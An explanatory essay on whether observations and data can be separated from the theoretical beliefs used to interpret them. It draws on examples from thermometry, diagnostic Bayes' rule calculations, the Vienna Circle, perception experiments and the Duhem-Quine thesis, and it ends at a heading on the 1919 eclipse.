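# Can facts and data be separated from the beliefs used to interpret them?

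## What do "fact", "data", "belief" and "credence" mean here?

Scientists, doctors and other experts interpret what they observe using beliefs they already hold about their instruments, their concepts and the causes of things. Philosophers of science have long asked how far anyone can separate the evidence from those beliefs, and the question also matters in statistics and in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. The logical empiricists, a twentieth-century philosophical movement, wanted to separate observation from theory so that observation could serve as a pure basis for judging theories. Later philosophers attacked that aim, and many now study how researchers produce and use data in practice.

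People use "fact" and "belief" to mean several different things, so the debate is hard to follow unless these terms are defined. A single thermometer reading can illustrate most of the differences.

### One thermometer reading

A nurse puts a glass thermometer in a patient's mouth, waits, and writes 38.4 °C on the chart. The patient also has a sore throat, and a doctor wants to know why. (The thermometer is a stock example, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009).)

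Data are the records that an observation or an instrument produces, before anyone draws conclusions from them. Here, they are the height of the mercury column and the number that the nurse copied from it. The nurse infers the patient's temperature from these data. Temperature is a different kind of quantity from the height of the column, which is a length. Metrologists, the scientists who study measurement, have separate terms for the two. The JCGM, the international committee behind the field's standard vocabulary, defines an "indication" as the value that an instrument provides, and notes that it need not be the same kind of value as that of the thing measured. It calls a value that represents the result of the measurement a "measured quantity value".

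To infer the patient's temperature from the height of the mercury, the nurse has to assume that mercury expands regularly with heat, that the manufacturer put the marks in the right places, that the thermometer stayed in long enough to warm up, and that the patient had not just drunk hot tea. Philosophers call such an assumption an auxiliary hypothesis when someone needs it to get a prediction from a theory. For example, the theory that the patient has a fever predicts a high reading only when combined with the auxiliary hypothesis that the thermometer works.

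Technicians can check some of these assumptions by calibrating the instrument. NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines calibration as first establishing how an instrument's indications relate to the values of known standards, then using that relation to turn later indications into results. The nurse has probably never thought about any of this, but if one of the assumptions is false, the reading is misleading anyway. An observation is "theory-laden" if its content, meaning or reliability depends on theoretical assumptions, as the reading on the chart does.

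A digital thermometer has some of the assumptions built in. Yoshihara, Zaitsu and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of the Axillary Temperatures Measured by a Predictive Electronic Thermometer*, used a model that takes about 20 seconds in the armpit and then displays a forecast of where the temperature would settle after ten minutes. So the data themselves are already the output of a small theory about how armpits warm thermometers. *The Epistemology of Measurement*, which draws on case studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a similar account of measurement in general. On this account, anyone who measures a quantity works with a simplified model of the physical process and uses the instrument's indication to estimate one of the quantities in that model. The step from indication to outcome always relies on theoretical and statistical assumptions.

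These assumptions are sometimes the very thing in dispute. In the nineteenth century the German physician Carl Wunderlich set normal body temperature at 37 °C. Modern averages come out lower, at 36.6 °C in one study of more than 35,000 patients. Either human bodies have cooled, or the old thermometers and methods gave figures that were too high. Protsiv, Ley and colleagues (2020), in *Decreasing human body temperature in the United States since the Industrial Revolution*, brought together 677,423 readings from three groups of Americans: veterans of the Union Army, participants in a national health survey of the early 1970s, and patients at Stanford between 2007 and 2017. After adjusting for age, height and weight, they found that average temperature had fallen by about 0.03 °C with each decade of birth. The readings are data. The fall in average body temperature, if it is real, is a phenomenon,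 meaning a stable feature of the world that researchers infer from data and then try to explain with a theory. (Protsiv and colleagues suggest that people now have less chronic inflammation.)

Their case that the thermometers don't explain the fall in temperatures rests mainly on the veterans. Within that group, men from earlier birth decades had higher temperatures, by about 0.02 °C a decade, and doctors presumably did not choose a thermometer by the patient's year of birth. But a man born in 1820 reached any given age twenty years before a man born in 1840, so doctors who examined both at the same age probably used an older thermometer on the first. A slow change in thermometers over those decades would produce the same pattern as a slow change in bodies. Their other argument is better, because temperatures also fell between the two modern groups, whose thermometers should have been similarly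 well calibrated.

Nobody knows which of the veterans' temperatures were taken in the mouth and which in the armpit. Protsiv and colleagues treat armpit readings as about 1 °C lower than mouth readings, while Yoshihara and colleagues cite studies that put the difference at 0.1 to 0.5 °C. If some of the veterans' readings were taken in the armpit, the true fall in temperature was larger than the measured one, but how much larger depends on which figure a researcher believes.

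Diagnosis is a further step. Suppose the nurse's reading of 38.4 °C is right. Whether it amounts to a fever depends on what is normal for a person of that age at that hour. Some doctors treat 37 °C as a sign of fever, yet Yoshihara and colleagues found that about 8 percent of healthy men in their twenties reached it in the afternoon. A reading of 38.4 °C leaves little doubt that the patient has a fever, but it does not identify the cause. To judge whether a sore throat is strep throat, a bacterial infection, doctors can use the Centor score, which gives one point each for a history of fever, pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender lymph nodes in the neck, and the absence of a cough. According to *Diagnostic Methods, Clinical Guidelines, and Antibiotic Treatment for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis*, 56 percent of the emergency-room patients with all four signs in the original sample had the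 bacterium in a throat culture, against 2.5 percent of those with none. Fever accounts for one of the four points, and even patients with all four were only slightly more likely than not to have the bacterium.

### Two meanings of "fact"

"Fact" can mean a state of the world, which does not depend on opinion, or a statement that somebody makes about the world. The patient's actual temperature is a fact in the first sense, and would be the same even if every doctor were wrong about it. "The patient's temperature is 38.4 °C" is a fact in the second sense. Chalmers (2013) gives another example in *What is this thing called Science?*, where "fact" can refer to the moon's mountains and craters themselves or to the statement that the moon has them.

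A statement's truth depends on how the world is. In Aristotle's version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* retells it, the statement that a man exists is true because the man exists, but his existence does not depend on the statement's truth. Philosophers still disagree about whether "fact" should refer to the true statement or to what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) includes one view that a fact is a true proposition. Other views place facts in the world, as states of affairs that obtain or as objects' having properties. On any of these views, we need one word for the patient's condition and another for the sentence about it.

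People have to learn concepts before they can make statements. Chalmers describes a child who learns the word "apple" and then applies it to a tennis ball. By the time the child can reliably report that there is an apple on the table, it already knows quite a lot about apples. The nurse's statement requires more, including the concept of temperature, a scale, and a convention about where on the body to measure, since the mouth and the armpit give different readings. These concepts and conventions determine what the statement means, but whether it is true then depends on the patient's body. The nurse could write 101.1 °F instead of 38.4 °C without changing the patient's temperature.

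Science works with statements. Darwin saw many new species on the voyage of the *Beagle*, but, as Chalmers points out, he contributed to biology only once he had described them in statements that other scientists could use. The question of whether facts can be separated from beliefs therefore concerns statements of fact. The patient's actual temperature is already separate from the nurse's beliefs, but what the nurse writes on the chart may depend on them.

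### Belief and credence

According to Jackson (2020), in *The relationship between belief and credence*, to believe something is to regard it as true. A doctor who believes that a patient has strep throat takes that as settled, prescribes an antibiotic and then considers the dose. Belief in this sense has no number attached, and philosophers often call it outright belief to make that clear. The alternatives to believing a claim are disbelieving it and withholding judgement.

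A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, which philosophers express as a probability from 0 to 1. A doctor whose credence that a patient has strep throat is 0.9 thinks the patient is nine times as likely to have it as not. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but she puts her credence at about 0.9999 in the first and about 0.9 in the second.

Belief and credence play different roles in reasoning. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel 2022), Staffel gives the example of a lottery with ten tickets, six held by one person and four by another. Someone can think the first person more likely to win without taking either one to be the winner. Once a person treats a claim as true, they rule out its negation for the time being and can use the claim as a premise in further reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether outright belief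 is anything more than a high credence, and much of that debate stems from two well-known puzzles, one about lottery tickets and one about the prefaces of books.

The mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked out the modern theory of credence in the 1920s and 1930s, measured it by what a person would do. In de Finetti's version, someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim if they regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Credence is different from a feeling of conviction. Ramsey observed that the beliefs people hold most strongly often come with hardly any feeling, since nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. The theory also doesn't require people to have numbers in their heads. Staffel quotes the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's comparison with temperature, which we assign to a gas even though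 its molecules don't carry numbers around. The number is part of the model, and people's actual confidence is probably much vaguer than 0.7.

Credences change as evidence comes in. A person's prior is their credence in a claim before they take in a piece of evidence, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. After examining the patient but before testing for strep, the doctor has a prior of 0.5 that the patient has it. When the test comes back positive, the doctor's posterior might be 0.95. Both terms are relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior after one test is the prior for the next.

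### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula that takes a person from prior to posterior. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 (or "1 to 1") and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the odds form.

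Suppose a rapid strep test is positive for 95 percent of people who have the infection and 5 percent of those who do not. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the doctor's prior is 0.5, the prior odds are 1. The posterior odds are 1 × 19 = 19, which is a probability of 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95.

Real tests come close to this. *Rapid diagnostic tests for group A streptococcal pharyngitis*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies, estimates that 86 percent of infected patients test positive and 96 percent of uninfected patients test negative, though the studies varied considerably in their methods. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 0.86 / 0.04, or about 21. A positive test takes a patient with all four Centor signs from a prior of 56 percent to a posterior of about 96 percent, and a patient with none of them from 2.5 percent to about 36 percent. Both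 calculations rely on a further auxiliary hypothesis, that the test performs equally well on both kinds of patient.

### Three questions

Chalmers examines a commonsense view of science in which careful, unprejudiced observers get facts directly through their senses, and these facts are independent of theory and give knowledge a firm foundation. Two doctors who disagree about the cause of a sore throat will normally agree that the thermometer shows 38.4 °C, which supports this view. But they also share beliefs about thermometers, and it is not obvious what they would agree on if they did not share them.

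In Bayes' rule, the prior is the doctor's own opinion, but the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, looks like a property of the test. Two doctors with very different priors could both accept that a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 19. But that figure comes from the test's 95 percent true-positive rate and 5 percent false-positive rate, which somebody had to estimate by studying particular patients and deciding which of them really had the infection.

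An expert has to choose what to report. The doctor could tell the patient "you have strep throat", or "there is a 95 percent chance that you have strep throat", or only that the result is 19 times as probable in someone who has it as in someone who does not. The first gives the patient a conclusion to act on but no idea how certain it is. To reach a conclusion from the last, the patient has to supply a prior, and may not have one.

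## Can anyone observe without a theory?

The logical empiricists hoped to base all of science on the kind of agreement two doctors reach about a thermometer reading. In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, the philosophers and scientists at the centre of the movement, argued about what a theory-free report would look like.

### Protocol sentences

The Circle thought of a theory as a system of sentences, and only another sentence can contradict a sentence; a patch of blue cannot. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logical empiricists held that scientists test theories against sentences that report observations, never directly against the things themselves. The Circle called the most basic of these reports protocol sentences. Its members disagreed about what protocol sentences describe and whether a scientist could ever have good reason to withdraw one.

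Otto Neurath, a sociologist and economist, argued in *Protocol Sentences* (1932) that a protocol should name the observer and describe an ordinary event, for example that at a certain time Otto perceived a table in the room. Such a sentence can be false, since Otto may have been lying or dreaming. Neurath thought that when a protocol conflicts with what scientists already accept, they can either revise what they accept or discard the protocol. He compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can never put it in dry dock.

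Moritz Schlick, the Circle's leader, replied in *On the Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that if agreement among sentences were the only test, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a history book. He wanted a point where sentences meet experience, and he found it in what he called affirmations, such as "here now blue". A person who understands this sentence while using it can't be wrong about it, because understanding it means attending to the patch it refers to. But the certainty lasts only as long as the experience. If somebody writes "here now blue" in a notebook, a later reader doesn't know where "here" was or when "now" was. If the writer adds a name, a place and a time, the result is one of Neurath's fallible protocols. Schlick accepted this, and treated affirmations as the point where testing ends, which leaves no certain sentences for anyone to reason from later.

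Carl Hempel, a younger logical empiricist, asked in 1952 whether observation reports should describe the observer's own sensations. Phenomenalists thought they should, because people can be certain only of how things appear to them. Hempel preferred reports of public events, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial or the clicking of a Geiger counter's amplifier. Everyday language for sensations is too coarse for precise tests, and nobody can check whether a litmus solution looks the same to someone else. The choice also mattered politically, because some Nazis held that Jews and Aryans think so differently that German students should not have to learn Einstein's physics. The logical empiricists answered that evidence open to anyone should decide which theories to accept, whoever proposed them.

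Pointer readings are the best candidates yet suggested for neutral reports, but it is hard to say where observation stops and theory starts. The empiricist physicist and philosopher Victor Lenzen noticed that the line moves with the purpose of the work. When a physicist uses a meter to measure a current, the pointer is in effect part of the observer, but when the physicist calibrates the meter, the pointer is the thing being observed. Hempel thought his own analysis would work wherever anyone drew the line. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hempel needs a definite line because he gives observational and theoretical claims a different status.

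Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, attacked the idea that any knowledge is simply "given" in experience in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). For knowledge to start from a given, a person must be able to have it without already knowing anything else. It must also support other beliefs. Sellars argued that nothing meets both conditions. A baby can have a bare sensation of red, but the sensation is neither true nor false, so no conclusion follows from it. The thought "this is red" does support conclusions, but to have it a person must know what counts as red and what kind of light shows colours properly.

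One of Sellars's examples is a tie salesman whose shop gets electric light. Under the new light he calls a tie green, then finds outside that it is blue. So he learns to say it "looks green". He can say this only because he knows what it is for a tie to be green and knows that the shop's lighting is misleading. Reports of how things look, which the phenomenalists took to be the simplest of all, therefore require more knowledge than reports of how things are.

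Sellars's argument suggests that knowledge cannot have a theory-free foundation, but it gives the two doctors no reason to doubt that they agree about the thermometer. Philosophers never found a universal observation language, and most no longer look for one.

### Does a theory change what a report means?

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson introduced the term "theory-laden" to describe observation. Philosophers have since used it for two claims that need different evidence. Meaning-ladenness is the claim that the words in an observation report take their meaning from a theory. Perceptual ladenness is the claim that people's beliefs alter what they see or hear. An experiment on eyesight can't show whether "mass" means the same thing in Newton's physics as in Einstein's. Someone who thinks the meaning changed can still believe that Newton and Einstein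 would have seen the same pointer in the same place.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a clear case of meaning-ladenness in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A visitor walks into a laboratory and finds a physicist among batteries, coils of wire and cups of mercury, watching a spot of light move along a scale. The light reflects off a small mirror on an iron bar, so the spot moves when the bar swings. The visitor asks what the physicist is doing, expecting to hear about the bar, but the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of the coils. The visitor won't understand this answer without a fair amount of electrical theory, although both of them can see the spot of light.

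Duhem's physicist could always fall back on the visitor's description and say that the spot moved two centimetres to the left. Hanson meant his own example to be more troubling. Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun goes round the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth goes round the sun, watch the dawn together. Hanson argued that in an important sense they do not see the same thing. Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun.

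Norton thinks Hanson confused two senses of "see". Tycho and Kepler receive the same light on their retinas but take it to be different things, much as two people can look at a house that only one of them recognises as a childhood home. This is a fair criticism of the example, though Hanson may not have meant it to undermine scientific evidence. The editor of his collected papers thinks he was mainly interested in how scientists reason about facts, beyond what deductive logic covers.

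Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher of science, argued in *Problems of Empiricism* (1965) that an observation sentence means nothing until somebody connects it to a theory, and that its meaning changes with the theory. If two theories differ enough, they will share no observation statements, and in his words "each theory will possess its own experience". No experiment could then decide between them, because no description of the result would be acceptable to both sides. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), held a similar view. On his account, a chemist who thinks heat is a fluid and one who thinks it is the motion of molecules can both write "temperature" in their notebooks and mean different things by it.

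Norton answers that scientists can "wind back" from a disputed description to an earlier stage of the same experiment that they can describe without the disputed terms. One example is the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in moving water. Light travels through still water at c/n, where c is its speed in empty space and n is the water's refractive index, about 1.33. When the water flowed at speed v in the same direction as the light, Fizeau found a speed of c/n + v(1 − 1/n²). The light therefore gained only about 43 percent of the water's speed, whereas simply adding the two speeds would give c/n + v.

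Fizeau explained this with the ether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. He took his result to confirm an older hypothesis that moving water drags the ether partly along with it. Einstein's special theory of relativity has no use for an ether, and it gives the same answer from its rule for combining velocities:

(c/n + v) / (1 + v/(cn)) ≈ c/n + v(1 − 1/n²), when v is much smaller than c

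An ether theorist and a relativist can both accept the procedures used in Fizeau's experiment. The experimenter gets the speed of the water by timing how much of it comes out of the pipe, the refractive index from how far water bends light, and the speed of the light from the shift in a pattern of bright and dark bands. Feyerabend could say that "velocity" means one thing to Fizeau and another to Einstein, but at the speed of water in a pipe the two theorists' different rules for velocity make no measurable difference.

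Norton also argues that Feyerabend must be wrong because many theories in the history of science lost to their rivals on the evidence. This argument is weaker, since Kuhn and Feyerabend disputed that reading of the history. Winding back also has limits. Some theory always remains in the description, even if it is only a theory of pipes and clocks. And, as Norton says, scientists can wind back only if somebody kept the records. The Union Army veterans' temperatures lack such records, so researchers who disagree about how to correct them have no neutral description to return to.

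### Does a theory change what people see?

Kuhn thought that scientists with different theories might literally see different things, and he relied on an experiment with playing cards. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, briefly showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five cards each. Between one and four of each student's cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row. On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise the normal cards and 114 to recognise the miscoloured ones.

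All but one of the students mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once, for example by calling the red six of spades an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students reported in-between colours for the red trick cards, such as purple or "rusty black". Sixteen became thoroughly confused, and one complained, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

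Students recognised trick cards much faster with practice. They needed 360 milliseconds on average for their first trick card, 230 after recognising one, and 84 after seeing two or three. These figures don't fit the overall trick-card average of 114, because even if every student had seen four trick cards, the average would be about 190. Bruner and Postman must have calculated the two sets of averages differently. The trick cards were clearly harder to recognise, but it isn't clear by how much.

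Kuhn's argument works only if the students actually had the experience of seeing a normal card. But they could instead have seen a coloured blur and reported the most likely card that fitted it. In *Theory Dependence and Observation*, Siegel and Silins distinguish a perceptual experience, which is how a scene looks to someone, from a perceptual belief, which is what that person concludes from looking. They think the card experiment alone can't show which of the two the students' expectations changed.

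Some of the American students who reported brown spades may have been describing the paint. Bruner and Postman had failed to get their trick cards printed, and had painted them in a red that was muddier than the real one. This matters because the in-between colours had looked like the best evidence of a change in experience, since hardly anyone would guess that a playing card is purple. The paint can't be the whole explanation, because Bruner and Postman had also used it on the normal red cards, and only 15 percent of students reported odd colours there. But Kempen, Hermans and colleagues, in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception* (1969), repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with 28 students and cards printed in the proper colours. The misnamed cards, the confusion and the effect of practice all came back, but without the paint, expectation produced no in-between colours.

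Kempen and colleagues concluded that expectation had changed the students' answers but not what they saw. Much of their evidence came from a separate experiment on nonsense syllables. People usually recognise familiar syllables after shorter exposures than unfamiliar ones. Kempen and colleagues asked people to pick out which of four flashed syllables matched one they had just heard, so that guessing a familiar syllable gave no advantage. Familiar syllables were then no easier to pick out. They didn't test the cards this way, so their conclusion about the cards is partly an extrapolation. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later repetition of the card study, from 2011, with a mixed outcome.

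Whatever the students saw at 50 milliseconds, they had recognised about 90 percent of the trick cards by the time the exposures reached a full second, and most scientists can look for longer than that.

The English physicist Arthur Worthington did not observe without a theory when he began studying splashes in the 1870s. He let drops of mercury or milk fall in near darkness, lit each one with a single spark and drew what he saw. He repeated this with new drops, setting the spark slightly later each time, until he had about 30 drawings that covered a twentieth of a second. They showed symmetrical stars and crowns. In 1894 he obtained plates sensitive enough to photograph the splashes, and the photographs were much less regular than the drawings.

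In *The Splash of a Drop*, a lecture from the same year, Worthington gave two explanations, only one of which concerns perception. When he looked through his old drawings, he found many irregular splashes that he had seen and drawn correctly. He had left them out because no two drops go wrong in the same way and he was trying to put together a single history from many drops. He told his audience that nobody could arrange the drawings into a story without some theory of how the liquid moves. So his idea of a perfect splash, which he called the "Auto-Splash", affected which observations he kept.

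His other explanation was that people overlook irregularity when they see something for only an instant. When he flashed an irregular photograph onto a screen, most viewers called the shape regular, and were surprised when they studied it in steady light. He had made the same mistake. Several times he watched a splash while a camera recorded it, wrote "quite regular" in his notes, and later found that the photograph showed an irregular splash. He suspected that observers look at a part of the circle where the rays are evenly spaced and imagine the rest. He also admitted that the darkness needed for photography made it hard to see.

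In the 1920s physicists in Vienna and Cambridge disagreed about which elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. To count the particles, observers sat in the dark and watched for faint flashes on a screen. Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna reported flashes from silicon and several other elements, but Ernest Rutherford's in Cambridge did not. In 1927 Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Vienna and asked Pettersson's assistants to watch the screen. Without telling them, he alternated between the normal arrangement and one in which no particle could reach it. They reported flashes at almost the same rate in both. A reported flash was therefore about as probable without particles as with them, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it was almost no evidence about silicon.

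Chadwick's test does not settle whether the assistants saw flashes or only thought they had, and the physicists didn't need to know. Pettersson himself had wanted a more reliable way to count. *Marietta Blau* (Galison, 1997) describes how he suggested that Blau, a physicist, try to record particles on photographic film, and how she first succeeded in 1925.

Observers also differ for reasons unrelated to their theories. In the eighteenth century Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, fired his assistant David Kinnebrook, who kept timing the passage of stars across the telescope's field 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. In the 1820s the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel found that careful observers regularly differ by a constant amount for each pair. Astronomers began to measure this difference, which they called the personal equation, and to correct for it. By 1887 they had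 a machine with artificial stars that measured each observer's error against the true time.

People also do not always see what they have learned to expect. Before Venus crossed the sun in 1874, astronomers practised on models to recognise the "black drop", a distortion in which the planet's image seems to stretch. According to Siegel and Silins, who draw on the historian Jessica Ratcliff, most of the astronomers did not see it on the day.

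### Is seeing closed to belief?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that perception is largely closed to belief. One of his main examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. If beliefs controlled what people see, this knowledge should remove the illusion. Fodor concluded that vision is a module, a part of the mind that processes signals from the eyes using its own built-in assumptions and has little access to what else the person knows. On this view, two scientists with normal eyesight who look at the same dial will see the same thing, whatever their theories. They may still form different beliefs about it, because people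 use everything they know when they form beliefs.

The philosopher Paul Churchland replied in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) that a few stubborn illusions don't show that vision in general is closed. People can decide to see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck or as a rabbit. People who wear lenses that turn everything upside down are helpless at first but manage quite well after some weeks. Churchland also pointed out that many nerve fibres run from higher areas of the brain back to the early stages of vision. His best argument works even if Fodor is right about modules. If every human visual system has the same assumptions built in, people will agree about what they see because they share a theory, and that theory may be false. For example, nearly everyone agrees that the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal, although they are the same length.

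Fodor answered that slow learning was irrelevant. Training can change what people see, but he needed to claim only that a physicist who adopts a new theory won't see a different dial the next day. This seems right for disputes between trained scientists, and Churchland's inverting lenses don't count against it. A radiologist can see a small tumour in an X-ray that a beginner misses, but she has spent years looking at X-rays, and two radiologists with rival theories of cancer have had much the same training.

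Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich later used the Müller-Lyer illusion against Fodor. In a 2006 paper they drew on older surveys in which people from some small-scale societies hardly experienced it, and argued that people may acquire the illusion in childhood by growing up among straight edges and square corners. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disagree in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025). They point out that other animals are subject to the illusion, that it works without straight lines and by touch, and that children born with cataracts experience it soon after surgery to remove them. If Amir and Firestone are right, Fodor can still use the illusion as an example, but so can Churchland, because it is then a false assumption that all of us share.

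By the 2010s psychologists had published hundreds of experiments in which beliefs, desires or moods seemed to change what people see. Firestone and Brian Scholl, in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), argued that none of them was convincing because they made the same few mistakes. Some experiments failed to separate what people see from what they judge, and some overlooked that participants often guess what the experimenter hopes to find. In a well-known experiment, people judged a hill to be steeper when they wore a heavy backpack. When Frank Durgin and colleagues (2009) told participants that the pack held equipment for measuring their muscles, the effect went away.

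Firestone and Scholl named a third mistake after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly long. An eye defect that made everything look stretched can't explain the figures, as some people once supposed, because his canvas would have looked stretched too and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to an earlier finding that people who hold a wide rod across their bodies judge a gap in front of them to be narrower. They asked people with a rod to show the width of the gap by adjusting a second gap, which ought to have looked narrower too. The participants still made the second gap too narrow, so the rod can't have been changing how gaps look.

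Firestone and Scholl's critique does not explain every case. Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) reported that people judged a Black face to be darker than a White one when the two pictures were equally bright on average. Firestone and Scholl blurred the pictures until viewers could no longer tell that the faces differed in race, and most viewers still judged the same one to be darker, so something in the pictures themselves was probably responsible. But in another of Levin and Banaji's experiments, people matched a racially ambiguous face to different shades depending only on the label beneath it. Differences between pictures can't explain that result, because the picture was the same each time. A defender of Fodor has to say that the label changed how people judged the shade but not how it looked, which may be true but is hard to test.

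Firestone and Scholl also set aside most effects of attention, because someone who looks at a different part of a scene will obviously see something different. Several psychologists objected to this in their replies. The exclusion may be reasonable for vision science, but attention can matter a great deal in a laboratory. If Worthington was right about his own mistakes, his eyes worked normally, but he looked at the regular part of the splash.

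### Priestley and Lavoisier

Some philosophers have concluded from claims like these that scientists with rival theories share no observations. The eighteenth-century dispute over burning is a good test because it was one of Kuhn's own examples. The English chemist Joseph Priestley believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, while the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed that they combine with oxygen. If theories determine what people see, the two men should have seen different things when they watched the same experiment.

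According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Priestley and Lavoisier both timed how long mice stayed alive and candles kept burning in closed jars, and got similar results. Priestley also taught Lavoisier a test for the quality of a gas. The chemist runs a sample of the gas into a tube of water that stands upside down in a bath, notes the water level, adds "nitrous air" (now called nitric oxide), and notes the level again. In modern chemistry, the explanation is that nitric oxide combines with oxygen to form a gas that dissolves in water, so the volume of gas in the tube shrinks and the water rises. Priestley did not believe in oxygen, and took the change to indicate how much phlogiston the sample contained. Lavoisier at first interpreted the test the same way. He later decided that it measured oxygen, but went on reporting the same water levels.

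So the strong conclusion is false, at least for Priestley and Lavoisier. "The water rose this far" is a theory-laden report, because it depends on beliefs about tubes, gases and scales. But both men shared those beliefs, which don't involve phlogiston or oxygen. They needed only a report that was neutral between their two theories, whereas the Vienna Circle had been looking for one that was neutral between all possible theories.

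But scientists can share observations only if both sides make them. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian thinks of the stone as struggling to fall, so he measures its weight, how high it was raised and how long it takes to come to rest. Galileo thinks of it as moving in part of a circle, so he measures the length of the string, the angle and the time of each swing. Each could take the other's measurements without giving up his own theory, but he would have no reason to. This is only a thought experiment, since no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments exist, but it makes a more plausible case for the influence of theory than the claim that the two men would see different stones.

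Agreement about what happened doesn't always settle the argument either. In 1926 the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated a famous attempt to detect the earth's motion through the ether, using an instrument in which that motion should shift a pattern of bright and dark bands. Earlier experimenters had found no shift, but Miller reported one. According to Norton, supporters and critics agreed on what Miller had reported and that, if correct, it favoured the ether over Einstein's theory. Einstein suspected that Miller had not allowed for temperature differences across the instrument.

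## When a prediction fails, which belief is to blame?

Every prediction depends on several beliefs, so its failure proves only that at least one of them is false. Einstein doubted Miller's instrument and Miller doubted relativity, and neither made a logical error.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Let T be a theory, A an auxiliary hypothesis, and E the result that they predict together. When an experiment gives some other result, the reasoning goes like this:

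If T and A are both true, E happens.
E did not happen.
So T and A are not both true.

T may be false, or A, or both. A doctor who is convinced that a patient has a fever, then reads 36.5 °C on the thermometer, can give up either the belief that the patient has a fever or the belief that the thermometer is accurate.

In a passage quoted in *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020), Duhem wrote that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone, only a whole group, and learns from a failed prediction that something in the group needs changing. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Duhem still thought some choices about what to change were better than others. He believed that physicists have a "good sense", which nobody can reduce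 to rules, and that it eventually lets them recognize when to stop patching a theory. He limited his claim to sciences like physics, and thought that physiologists could often test a hypothesis more simply.

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He pictured a person's beliefs as one connected fabric, which he later called a "web of belief", that touches experience only at its edges. Beliefs about the objects around us lie near the edge, and logic and mathematics lie near the centre. Beliefs meet experience together, "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman 2019). When experience conflicts with the web, the person has to change something, but can choose among many different changes. Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if the person changes enough elsewhere, for example by dismissing the experience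 as a hallucination or by revising a law of logic. He also thought that any belief could be revised.

People often treat the two claims as one, "the Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem's claim follows from the three lines above, but Quine's does not. The three lines don't guarantee that, for every theory and every result that conflicts with it, there is some other auxiliary hypothesis that together with the theory would have predicted the result. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made this objection, and Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial.

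Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, objected in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that Quine's phrase "can be held true" might mean only that people are able to go on believing something, which nobody doubts. To threaten science, Quine needed to show that they can always do so reasonably. Laudan argued that Quine had shown at most that a theory can be made consistent with any result, and consistency is easy to achieve. The doctor who stops trusting the thermometer can keep believing that the patient has a fever, but the thermometer then gives no support to that belief.

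Laudan's objection to Quine seems right, but it doesn't apply to Duhem, who never said that all the choices were equally reasonable. Scientists still have to decide which belief to give up.

### The eclipse of 1919

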